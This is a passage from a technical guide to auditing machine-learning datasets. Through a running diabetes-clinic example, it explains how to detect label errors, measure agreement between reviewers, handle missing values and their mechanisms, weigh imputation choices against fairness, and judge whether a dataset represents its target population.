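3. Flag a record if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, take the most probable.
4. Count the flagged records for each pair of labels, which gives an estimate of how many errors there are in each direction.

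For example, patients labelled "yes" in the diabetes file might have an average predicted probability of diabetes of 0.40, and those labelled "no" might have an average predicted probability of 0.94 of not having it. A patient labelled "no" with a 0.55 probability of diabetes would be flagged, because 0.55 is above the "yes" threshold of 0.40 and the remaining 0.45 is below the "no" threshold of 0.94. Each label needs its own threshold because the model gives low probabilities to a rare outcome even when it is right.

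The method suits some labels better than others. If a photograph very probably shows a cat, the label "dog" is very probably wrong. But if 100 people each have a 55% risk of diabetes, about 45 of them will stay healthy, and their "no" labels are correct. The flags in the diabetes file would therefore show which charts to read first, not which labels are wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to find possible label errors in the test sets of ten popular datasets. Researchers use these test sets to compare models. The team showed flagged items to five online workers each and counted an item as an error if fewer than three agreed with its label. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. Rates ranged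 from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

These figures are minimums because the workers never saw the unflagged items. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged images, and found problems in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the software had left 89% of the images unflagged, most of the errors were among them, and the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%. A team that checks only the flagged records therefore can't calculate its dataset's error rate. It needs a random sample for that, and can then use the flags to find errors to correct.

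Later work confirms that the method's success varies.

- **Small photographs:** on versions of CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, confident learning estimated between 70% and 101% of the true error rate, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). Some versions contained human annotators' errors and others contained artificial random ones. On a similar set with 100 classes and human errors, it estimated 34.7% when the true rate was 41.3%.
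- **Medical images:** *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that the method's flags tend to be correct but that it misses many wrong labels, especially when those labels have already made the model worse.
- **Tables:** *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) points to earlier comparisons in which the success of such detectors depended heavily on the balance between classes, the columns and the kind of error.

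Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true label. The diabetes file breaks this assumption, since the labels miss rural cases more often than urban ones. If the model's inputs show where patients live, it will learn to predict "no" for rural patients, and confident learning won't flag many of the missed cases. Larson and Leach found the same weakness in RVL-CDIP, where models were confident about wrong labels because the same mistakes occurred throughout the training data. One recurring page contains only a notice that an image is not available online. Most copies are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 models that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy in the test data as an advertisement.

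### What relabelling ImageNet revealed

In ReImageNet, the most thorough recent check of ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues had people relabel all 50,000 images that researchers use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one correct label.

The 12% estimate and the earlier one of nearly 20% differ mostly because they define errors differently. The experts in 2021 counted an image as a problem if both its original label and the model's suggestion were correct. Without those images, their figures imply an error rate of roughly 9%. An error rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor says how they counted images with more than one correct label.

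The annotators had training, written guidelines and a group chat for questions, but the guidelines still had to change during the work. At first they were supposed to label every visible object. They zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The rule was then changed to label what stands out at first sight. The diabetes team should expect to revise its criteria too, on a smaller scale. It could try them on 30 charts and make changes before starting the 400.

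Errors also pass into datasets derived from the original, sometimes at a higher rate. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that models had failed to classify. Models fail on mislabelled images as well as difficult ones, so selecting their failures also selects labelling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used ReImageNet and other checks to estimate that between 36% and 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label. A team offered a "difficult cases" subset of a medical dataset should audit the subset separately.

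### Agreement between reviewers

If two competent reviewers often disagree about the same chart, neither is a reliable reference source. The plain share of charts on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever the charts contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

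Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 charts.

| | Doctor B: diabetes | Doctor B: no diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: diabetes | 6 | 5 |
| Doctor A: no diabetes | 3 | 86 |

Doctor A and Doctor B agree on 92 of the 100 charts. Doctor A answers "diabetes" for 11% of the patients and Doctor B for 9%, so they would agree on 0.11 × 0.09 + 0.89 × 0.91 = 82% of them by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The doctors agree on only six of the 14 patients whom at least one of them considers diabetic.

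Kappa depends on how common the condition is. If half of the patients had diabetes and the doctors still agreed on 92 charts, kappa would be 0.84. So the team can't fairly compare a kappa from a specialist clinic with one from the general population. Kappa also doesn't show whether the doctors are right. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may share a mistaken rule and agree perfectly. Similarly, Volkov and colleagues note that majority votes among online workers reduce random mistakes but not biases the workers share.

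A good kappa can also hide a problem with one distinction. Larson and Leach's reviewers reached 0.74 on a related measure for several raters, which by convention counts as substantial agreement, but their own criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear. Reading the disagreements is often more useful than calculating another statistic, because they show which part of the criteria needs rewriting.

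Reviewers' mistakes also affect the error rate. If the reviewer misreads 2% of the diabetes charts, about eight of the 20 apparent label errors are really the reviewer's. A second doctor should recheck all 20, but rechecking only those can lower the rate but not raise it. The second doctor should therefore also read some charts where the first reviewer agreed with the label, as Larson and Leach's project lead did with a sample of the pages that reviewers had passed.

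### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

Every method so far checks whether the recorded label fits its definition, so none can show that the definition itself is wrong for the task.

The algorithm mentioned earlier, which used the cost of care as a measure of illness, is the standard example. An auditor who compared its labels with hospital bills would have found them accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem either. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting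 the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the result on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The patients and their records were the same, so the improvement came from changing what the model had to predict.

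A team can look for this fault before training. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Someone who knows how the clinics work has to answer it, but data can help. The team can take a small sample with similar numbers from each group, measure the outcome in more than one way, and see whether the choice of measure changes which group appears to be in greater need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* made a similar comparison with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, using total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible labels.

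The label in the diabetes file has a similar weakness, since it can't record a case that nobody tested for. If an untested rural patient has diabetes, the chart contains no sign of it either, so the reviewer marks the "no" as correct. The 11 rural errors don't include these patients, so the true number of missed cases may be higher. The team therefore asks the reviewers to note, for every "no", whether the chart contains any blood test from the five years. If many rural charts contain none, correcting the known errors won't be enough, and the team can only learn how many cases are missing by offering some of the untested patients a test.

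## Counting missing values and finding out why they are missing

In the diabetes file, blood sugar at the first visit is missing for 3,600 of the 20,000 patients (18%). A laboratory may have lost their results at random, or their doctors may have seen no reason to test them, and a model would learn something different in each case.

### What to count

The usual starting point is to count the missing values in each column, but the team also has to count complete records directly, because a low count in every column can still leave many records incomplete. Suppose a file has 12 columns and each is missing 5% of its values. If the gaps fall independently, only 54% of the records are complete (0.95¹²). If the gaps all fell in the same records, 95% would be complete, and if they never overlapped, only 40% would.

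Missing values often occur in the same records. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, examined Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records in which three columns are missing about 6%, 6% and 2% of their values. If these gaps were independent, about 13% of the records would be incomplete, but only 7.4% are, because most people with no type of employer on record have no occupation either. Gaps that occur together often have the same cause, such as a skipped page of a form.

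Next, the team counts the gaps in each group.

| Place | Patients | No blood-sugar reading | With a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 15,000 | 1,500 (10%) | 13,500 |
| Rural | 5,000 | 2,100 (42%) | 2,900 |
| All | 20,000 | 3,600 (18%) | 16,400 |

The 18% average describes neither group. Large differences like this also occur in real data. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) cites a survey of more than 23,000 US high-school students. The education of a student's second caregiver was missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from under-represented minorities.

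Counting missing values by period can reveal a change in procedure, such as new software or a new rule about whom to test. It can also reveal results that have not arrived yet. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) points out that reporting delays can be recognised only by comparing snapshots of the same people over time. If readings are missing for 35% of the patients who joined in the file's last three months, the team could ask for a second export later and see whether the gaps have filled.

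To find out how many patients are missing from the file entirely, the team needs an outside count, such as each clinic's own record of eligible patients per year. If a clinic had 900 eligible patients and the file has rows for only 600, a third are missing, even if those rows have no empty cells.

Some missing entries are recorded as if they were values, such as the "Unknown" smoking status in the Kaggle stroke table. Numerical codes such as 0 or 999 also distort averages. The recorded blood-sugar readings in the diabetes file average about 99 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the supplier had written 0 in the 3,600 empty cells, the average would drop to 82, and with 999 it would rise to 261. Such codes usually show up as a spike in a chart of how often each value occurs. Someone who knows the column then has to judge whether the spike marks missing data, since 0 is impossible for blood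 sugar but ordinary for cigarettes per day.

The opposite mistake is to count a cell as missing when it should be empty. Feng and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people whether they saw a doctor for an illness and, if so, how quickly they got care. Anyone who answers "no" to the first question should skip the second, so filling in an answer for them would make no sense.

### Three mechanisms

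Statisticians sort the causes of missing data into three mechanisms, which Donald Rubin described in 1976.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any value, recorded or unrecorded. A courier drops a box of blood samples that came from a random mix of patients.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** the chance of a gap depends only on data in the file. Rural clinics order fewer blood tests, but within each area the patients with and without a test have similar blood sugar.
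- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the chance of a gap depends on something the file doesn't contain, often the missing value itself. Rural doctors order a test when a patient looks unwell, without writing down why, so patients with normal blood sugar are more likely to have no reading.

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. They are random only among people who have the same values in the recorded columns.

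The mechanism determines whether the team can correct for the gaps. Suppose the recorded readings average 98 mg/dL for urban patients and 106 for rural ones. The plain average of all 16,400 readings is 99.4, which gives rural patients too little weight because many of them have no reading. Under MAR, the team can correct this by weighting each group's average by its share of the file, which gives 0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 106 = 100. Under MNAR, the same correction can increase the error. If the untested rural patients average 96, the true average for the file is just under 99, which is closer to the uncorrected 99.4 than to the corrected 100.

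### Little's test

The best-known test of whether gaps are MCAR comes from the statistician Roderick Little, who published it in 1988. If gaps are completely random, patients with a blood-sugar reading should resemble those without one in every other respect. The test sorts the records by their pattern of gaps and compares the averages:

d² = Σ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of records with pattern j, and ȳⱼ contains the averages of the columns present in those records. μⱼ contains the averages of the same columns estimated from the whole file, and Sⱼ contains those columns' estimated variances and covariances. Dividing by the variances puts columns with different units on the same scale, and including the covariances prevents two closely related columns from counting twice. If the gaps are MCAR, d² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal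 the number of columns present in each pattern, summed over the patterns, minus the number of columns in the file.

A version with only two columns, place and blood sugar, shows how this works. Code urban as 0 and rural as 1, so that the average of the place column is the rural share. This share is 25% in the whole file, 17.7% among the 16,400 patients with a reading and 58.3% among the 3,600 without one. The variance of the place column is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Blood sugar adds nothing to the sum, because only one of the two patterns contains it. So

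d² = [16,400 × (0.177 − 0.25)² + 3,600 × (0.583 − 0.25)²] / 0.1875

which is about 2,600. There is (2 + 1) − 2 = 1 degree of freedom, and under MCAR the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The team can rule out MCAR, although the counts of 10% and 42% had already made that plain. The test is more useful for a file with small gaps in many columns.

With 20,000 records, the test also rejects MCAR over trivial differences. When only one column has gaps, a correlation of 0.014 between the gaps and another column is enough. After a rejection, the analyst therefore has to check how large the differences are.

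A result that doesn't reject MCAR is even harder to use. Little's test assumes normally distributed data, and Aleksić (2025), in *Testing MCAR via Covariances*, found it highly sensitive to that assumption. According to Bordino and Berrett (2024), in *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices*, Little doubted that his test would be effective without normal data and an exceptionally large sample. Aleksić's own test, which checks whether values in one column tend to be higher or lower where another column has gaps, outperformed Little's in every simulated scenario.

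The main limitation of MCAR tests, which no improved test can remove, is that they cannot detect some gaps that are MNAR. Bordino and Berrett describe an earlier proof that nobody can rule out MCAR if a single population could have produced the data seen under every pattern of gaps. For example, patients with high blood sugar might avoid the test, while blood sugar is unrelated to age, place and every other column. Patients with and without readings would then look the same in every other column, so no test of MCAR could detect that the gaps were MNAR.

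### Why the data can't establish MAR

Gaps in clinical data are rarely MCAR, so most teams assume MAR instead, which common methods of filling gaps require. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2019) describe a culture of blindly assuming MAR. They prove that data can contradict MAR only if at least two columns have gaps, and can never verify it.

Suppose blood sugar and body mass index both have gaps, while age and place are complete. If values are missing at random (MAR), then among patients of the same age and place whose body mass index is recorded, heavier patients should be no more likely to have a blood-sugar reading. If they are more likely, the gaps aren't MAR. If there is no difference, blood sugar itself may still have influenced who got a test, and the team can't check this without the missing readings. Even this partial check is impossible when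 blood sugar is the only column with gaps.

Mohan and Pearl recommend drawing a causal diagram with a node for whether each value is present. An arrow from place to "reading present" is compatible with data missing at random (MAR), while an arrow from blood sugar to "reading present" makes the data missing not at random (MNAR). People who know how the clinics work have to decide where the arrows go.

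Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which gaps arise in medical records.

- Some patients have poor access to care. A rural clinic may have no laboratory nearby. If the file records place, and nothing else affects testing, the gaps are MAR.
- Guidelines tell doctors whom to test, for example anyone above a certain body mass index. The gaps are MAR if the file has the values on which the guideline depends.
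- Doctors order a test when they expect an abnormal result, for reasons that they don't record. These gaps are MNAR.

All three can produce the same 42%. Medical studies reviewed by Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that doctors' expectations strongly affect which values are recorded. In some records, whether a test was recorded is more closely related to the patient's outcome than the test result is. General practitioners are also more likely to record a patient's weight if the patient is under- or overweight.

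The team should ask several rural clinics who decides on a blood test, where the sample goes and how the result gets into the record. If the answers don't rule out that the values are missing not at random (MNAR), the next step is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the missing values.

| Assumed average of the untested rural patients | Resulting average for all rural patients |
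|---|---|
| 96 mg/dL (doctors test those who look ill) | 101.8 |
| 106 mg/dL (same as the tested patients) | 106.0 |
| 116 mg/dL (those at high risk avoid the test) | 110.2 |

To test a model, the team fills the gaps under each assumption, retrains the model and compares which patients the clinics would invite for a blood test. If the lists barely differ, the team can accept not knowing why the values are missing, but if hundreds of rural patients move on or off the list, it needs better data. Few researchers do this. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning papers on clinical prediction, in which 65% mentioned missing data, fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it, and 24% analysed how their handling of it affected the conclusions.

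### What to do about the gaps

| Option | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | The remaining records still resemble the target population | One group has most of the gaps, or patients in the clinic have gaps too |
| Drop the column | Other columns contain much of the same information | The column is one of the best predictors |
| Fill each gap with one value | The missing values are close to an average or a prediction | The gaps are MNAR, or the spread of values matters |
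| Multiple imputation | The gaps are MAR, and the model that fills them is sound | Unrecorded facts decide which values are missing |
| Add a missing-value indicator | A gap will mean the same in use as in training | Clinics change whom they test, or people hide values on purpose |
| Go back and collect | Someone can still find the result or the patient | Nobody ever took the measurement |

Complete-case analysis drops every record with a missing value. It would leave the diabetes team with 13,500 urban and 2,900 rural patients, reducing the rural share from 25% to 17.7% in a file meant for a region that is 40% rural. This method is still common because it is the default in much statistical software.

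Deleting incomplete records does less harm to some predictions than to averages. Mohan and Pearl give an example in which complete records can show the right relation between income and work experience even when people withhold their income because of its amount. Similarly, deletion would not distort the relation between blood sugar and later diabetes if, among patients with the same blood sugar, whether they were tested was unrelated to whether they later fell ill. This condition would fail if a doctor ordered tests because of a family history that isn't in the file. Even if it held, the clinics would need a prediction for patients who arrive without a reading.

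**Dropping the column** keeps all 20,000 patients but discards 16,400 readings of what is probably one of the best predictors of diabetes. Dropping makes more sense for a minor column. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues removed the incomplete columns from three datasets, the accuracy of their decision trees changed by less than two percentage points, but the differences between groups changed much more. Among Titanic passengers, the gap in predicted survival between first class and the other classes fell from 35 to 17 points, while the gap between women and men rose from 67 to 90.

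**Filling each gap once.** Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the column's average, which here would give all 3,600 patients with no reading a value of 99.4. This shrinks the column's spread by about 9% and weakens its relationship with the other columns. A better estimate may come from a regression on the other columns or from the most similar complete records.

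Using each group's own average sounds like an obvious improvement, but it can backfire. Jeanselme and colleagues show that the average squared error of this method is

(recorded average − missing average)² + variance of the missing values

where everything refers to one group. If the untested rural patients average 96, filling their gaps with the rural average of 106 is off by 10, while the overall average of 99.4 is off by only 3.4. If they average 116, the rural average is again off by 10 and the overall average by 16.6. The better method depends on values that nobody has.

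More advanced methods have a related weakness. They learn from records where the value is present and use what they learned to fill in records where it is absent, which may be quite different. In *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026) corrected for this difference under MAR and reduced the typical error by only 3% on average in simulations. The correction doesn't help with MNAR.

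**Multiple imputation** fills each gap several times with different plausible values, because a single filled-in value would look as certain as a real measurement. A widely used version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), has four steps.

1. Fill every gap with a rough guess, such as the median.
2. Take one incomplete column, predict it from all the others, and replace its guesses with random draws from the range of likely values.
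3. Do the same for the other incomplete columns, and go round several times.
4. Repeat the whole process to get, say, ten completed copies of the file.

The team can then train a model on each copy and average the predictions. For an estimate such as the average blood sugar, the total variance is W + (1 + 1/m)B, where W is the average variance within a copy, B is the variance between the copies' estimates and m is the number of copies. A large B means the estimate depends heavily on the values used to fill the gaps. But if the data are missing not at random (MNAR), all ten copies can be wrong in the same direction, and B doesn't measure that shared error.

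The team can add an indicator column that is 1 where the reading is missing and 0 elsewhere, and fill the gap itself with any fixed value. Feng and colleagues explain the effect in a linear model where gaps are filled with 0. If the model multiplies blood sugar by w and the indicator by b, a missing reading has the same effect as a reading of b/w. Training sets w and b, so it also sets this replacement value to the one that best predicts the label. With w = 0.02 and b = 1.9, the replacement value is 95 mg/dL.

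They also prove that imputation without an indicator can lower the best accuracy a model can reach under a fairness constraint, because it erases the information about which values were missing. This can happen with any imputation method and any amount of data. In their tests with linear models on census and criminal-justice data, indicators made little difference when gaps were MCAR or MAR and helped clearly when they were MNAR. A drawback of indicators is that people may learn to leave out unfavourable facts if a blank gets them a better score.

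The missing results may still exist. If the rural clinics sent their samples to a city laboratory whose system never passed on the results, the team might recover 1,200 of the 2,100 missing readings and cut the rural gap from 42% to 18%. If nobody took a sample, a new test can't show what a patient's blood sugar was years ago, but it can help explain why the readings are missing. Mohan and Pearl mention studies that follow up a random sample of the people with missing values. If 200 untested rural patients took a test now, along with 200 who had been tested before, the team could see whether the two groups differ today.

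### When the pattern changes after training

A model that has learned from which values are missing depends on that pattern staying the same. Suppose 3% of patients without a reading developed diabetes, compared with 9.1% of those with one, because doctors tested the patients they were worried about. The model learns that a missing reading means low risk, which is correct as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way.

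Then a rural laboratory closes, and 1,000 patients who would previously have been tested have no blood sugar reading. About 91 of them will develop diabetes, but a model that relied only on the reading being missing would predict 30. Neither the patients nor the relation between blood sugar and diabetes has changed. A model without a missing-value indicator can fail in the same way if every missing reading was filled in with the same value, since it can learn to recognise that value.

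*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies linear models for data in which some values go unreported at random and nothing marks the gaps. It shows that when the rate of unreported values changes, the best model for the old data can do arbitrarily worse on the new data than always predicting the average. This is a worst-case result, so most models will be affected less. If the data do mark the gaps, the problem reduces to a change in the mix of inputs, for which correction methods exist. This is a good reason never to store a missing reading as 0.

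Such changes are likely because a hospital that introduces a model may start collecting its inputs more carefully. The team can test for the effect before it buys the file. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) trains models under one missingness mechanism and tests them under another, with missing rates of 10% and 50%, and divides the accuracy with gaps by the accuracy on complete data. The diabetes team could take test patients who have readings and run three separate tests, deleting some readings at random in the first, only rural patients' readings in the second, and only low readings in the third. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% in one of these tests, the ratio is 0.75, and the clinics need to know which change in how patients are tested would cause that drop.

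### Conflicting evidence on fairness

Missing values are more common in some groups than others, so the way a team handles them can change how a model treats those groups. Three studies reach different conclusions about what to do.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue against ignoring incomplete records. They used the Adult data, records of criminal defendants in Florida and the Titanic's passenger list, all of which had real missing values. In each dataset, they compared the rates of a favourable outcome for two pairs of groups. In all six comparisons, the difference between the groups was smaller among the incomplete records than among the complete ones. In Adult, the share earning over $50,000 was 20 percentage points higher for men than for women in the complete records and 11 points higher in the incomplete ones.

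They then trained six kinds of model, either dropping the incomplete records or filling the gaps with the average or most common value. Models trained on the filled data were usually more accurate. The effect on fairness varied, but filling the gaps produced most of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) found in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* that deletion was, on average, the fairest way to handle missing values. They took complete versions of Adult, the Florida data and a German credit dataset, then created gaps at a 50% rate in one or two columns under each of the three mechanisms. They compared deletion with three simple kinds of imputation, using four kinds of model and three fairness measures. Filling gaps with the most common value or from similar records was the least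 fair on average. The mechanism had no significant effect of its own on fairness.

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that no method of filling in missing values is consistently the fairest. They predicted short-term survival for 36,296 intensive-care patients from 67 laboratory tests, many of which were missing. Replacing missing results with the overall average or with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave almost the same accuracy overall. But suppose the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk. With separate averages, it would miss a larger share of the Black patients who died than of the other patients who died. With the overall average, it would miss a smaller share. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), with group membership and indicators of which values were missing, gave the smallest difference in accuracy between ethnic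 groups but the largest between patients with private insurance and those with other insurance.

The studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement.

| | Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Bhatti and colleagues | Jeanselme and colleagues (hospital data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Real, in three columns per dataset | Artificial, in one or two columns | Real, across 67 tests |
| Test data | Gaps filled for the comparison with deletion | Complete | Gaps filled |
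| Fairness measure | Rates of favourable predictions | Those rates and two error rates | Accuracy and missed high-risk patients |
| Deletion | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Multiple imputation | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

Bhatti and colleagues removed the 3,620 Adult records with real gaps so that they could start with complete data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had found those records to be fairer, so the two studies measured the effect of deleting different people. Testing on complete data also misses one harm of deletion, because the model never has to deal with a patient who lacks a reading. Half of the Adult training data is still about 15,000 records, whereas patients in the hospital data had about 41 of the 67 tests on average, so deletion would have left almost nobody.

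The choice of fairness measure also matters. Bhatti and colleagues point out that the difference between groups may be smaller among incomplete records only because favourable outcomes are rarer there for everyone. If 30% of one group and 20% of another have high incomes, the difference is 10 points. With shares of 6% and 4%, it is 2 points, though the ratio is the same. Equal rates can also be the wrong aim in medicine. If diabetes is more common in rural areas, a model that invites equal shares of urban and rural patients will miss more rural cases.

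None of the three sets of findings supports deleting incomplete records by default in the diabetes file, where doing so would remove 42% of one group and 10% of the other. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several methods and comparing the results for each group, which is more work but fits all three sets of findings. The test records should have the same kinds of gaps that the clinics' records will have.

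### Why there is no universal cut-off

Many teams would like a simple rule, such as rejecting any column with more than 10% or 20% missing. The harm depends on how much is missing multiplied by how different the missing values are, and only the first of these is visible. When a team ignores the gaps, the error in a column's average is

share missing × (recorded average − missing average)

Gaps that are completely random don't bias a column, even one that is 40% empty. But a column that is only 5% empty can be useless if the gaps are mostly in one group. In the diabetes file, 5% is 1,000 patients. If 800 of them were among the 1,600 who developed the disease, half of the cases that matter most for training would have no reading.

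Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Caton and others, which found that missing rates between 1% and 10% had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. This is weak support for a 10% cut-off, because the study created only MCAR gaps, the least harmful kind.

A team can still set limits on missing values for its own project, as long as it sets them for each important column and each group, and treats a breach as a reason to investigate. The diabetes file would have passed a 20% limit applied to the whole blood-sugar column, but with the same limit applied to each group, the team would have investigated the rural clinics.

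## Comparing the dataset with the population it must serve

Even with every gap filled, three-quarters of the patients in the diabetes file would live in urban areas, compared with 60% of the people in the region where the clinics will use the model. People use "representative" in several ways, so the team has to decide what it means by the word before it can say how much this difference matters.

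### Meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about the term "representative" in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six uses they found. Some writers use the word as praise, without evidence. Others use it for a typical case, or as a vague term that they make precise later by describing how they drew the sample. The other three uses describe properties a team could want in a dataset: selection that favours nobody, the same proportions as the population, or coverage of every group.

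The surest way to prevent hidden selection bias is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances can differ. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with such a sample, a model's average error on test cases can be a fair guide to its average error on people who weren't sampled. Suppose researchers pick two people at random from a population of four, train a model on one and test it on the other. Whether Anna, one of the four, is the test case or outside the sample, the training record is equally likely to come from any of the other three, so on average the model makes the same prediction for her. The result holds for any kind of model, but it concerns totals and averages, and Zhang and colleagues leave individual predictions to future research.

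The diabetes team can't rely on this because residents who never visited a clinic in the two hospital networks had no chance of entering the file, and nobody knows what the chance was for each of the others.

A miniature has the same proportions as the population, however it was selected. Checking those proportions is easier than checking the chances of selection, but matching them gets harder as the list of characteristics grows. In an experiment with US census data, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard matched samples on just sex, nine categories of race and three age bands, which made 54 groups. Groups that are small in the population are also small in a miniature. HAM10000, a widely used set of skin images from Austria and Australia, has about 20 images of lighter skin for every one of darker skin. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) argue that this imbalance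 may reflect the patients the images came from, yet all five models they trained on HAM10000 were worse at recognising cancer on darker skin.

Coverage means having enough records from each relevant group, whatever its share of the population. Dataset makers in machine learning use this sense of representativeness most often. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that, of 108 papers introducing datasets in a special track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, 61% described their data in terms of coverage and 14% as a miniature of the population. About 9% asserted that the data were representative without explaining how. One text dataset was described as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The drawback of coverage is that averages computed from the data no longer match those of the population.

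### Does a dataset have to be representative at all?

Some epidemiologists think researchers worry too much about representativeness. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but write that representativeness "is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They give the example of immunologists, who don't look for a representative sample of hamsters.

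Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) report in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* that most commentators on that article agreed with it. But Sikorski and colleagues think its argument mixes up two purposes, estimating an average effect and learning how the effect varies. Suppose a diet programme prevents diabetes far better in people with very high blood sugar, who are rare. A random sample gives the right average effect for the population, but contains too few of these people to show how the effect depends on blood sugar. A sample with many of them shows this clearly, but it gives the wrong average unless the researchers know how common such people are and correct for it. Sikorski and colleagues therefore define representativeness for one question at a time. The sample has to match the population only on other factors that could change the effect under study, and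 the same causes must be at work in both.

Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, calls representativeness neither necessary nor sufficient. He judges a finding by how well it carries over to a stated population, which researchers can assess only if they have measured the characteristics that change the result.

These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, because the right kind of sample depends on the task.

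| Task | What the data need |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many people in the region will develop diabetes, or how accurate the model will be there on average | Known chances of selection, or failing that the region's proportions |
| Train a model that has to work for every group | Coverage |
| Find out whether a treatment works | A match on the factors that change its effect |

The first row is the least controversial. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* uses type 2 diabetes as its example of when representativeness is crucial, because a health service planning its budget needs to know how common the disease is among the people it serves. To build a risk model, however, the team wants plenty of rural patients in the training data, even more than their share of the population if possible. The data for estimating overall performance should match the region's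 proportions.

### Choosing the characteristics and the benchmark

The comparison has four steps.

1. List the characteristics that could change the outcome, the measurements or the model's errors.
2. Find a benchmark, meaning a trusted count of the target population by those characteristics.
3. Compare the dataset with the benchmark, first on one characteristic at a time and then on combinations.
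4. Find out how people or cases got into the dataset.

For diabetes, the characteristics to compare would include age, sex, weight, ethnicity and place of residence. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) also recommends reporting differences in how common the disease is. These are easy to forget because they concern the label rather than the patients' backgrounds.

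The usual benchmarks are a census, a disease registry or a large official survey. The benchmark has to describe the target population, and the region's full census doesn't, because it includes children and people who already have diabetes. UK Biobank, for example, a collection of health data from about half a million volunteers, invited only people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of 22 assessment centres. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted the census data to the same ages and places. They also used only characteristics for which the census and UK Biobank had asked the same or a similar question.

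Sometimes the best available comparison data measure something slightly different from how the system will be used. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) compared 18,707 health questions from AI benchmarks with national data on visits to US doctors. Managing a chronic disease was the reason for 39% of visits but the subject of only 5.5% of the questions. People over 65, who visit doctors most often, accounted for 4.6% of the questions. Gaps this large are worrying, but people may ask a chatbot about things for which they would never book an appointment. If the test is meant to reflect how people use chatbots, a log of real questions to chatbots would be a better comparison.

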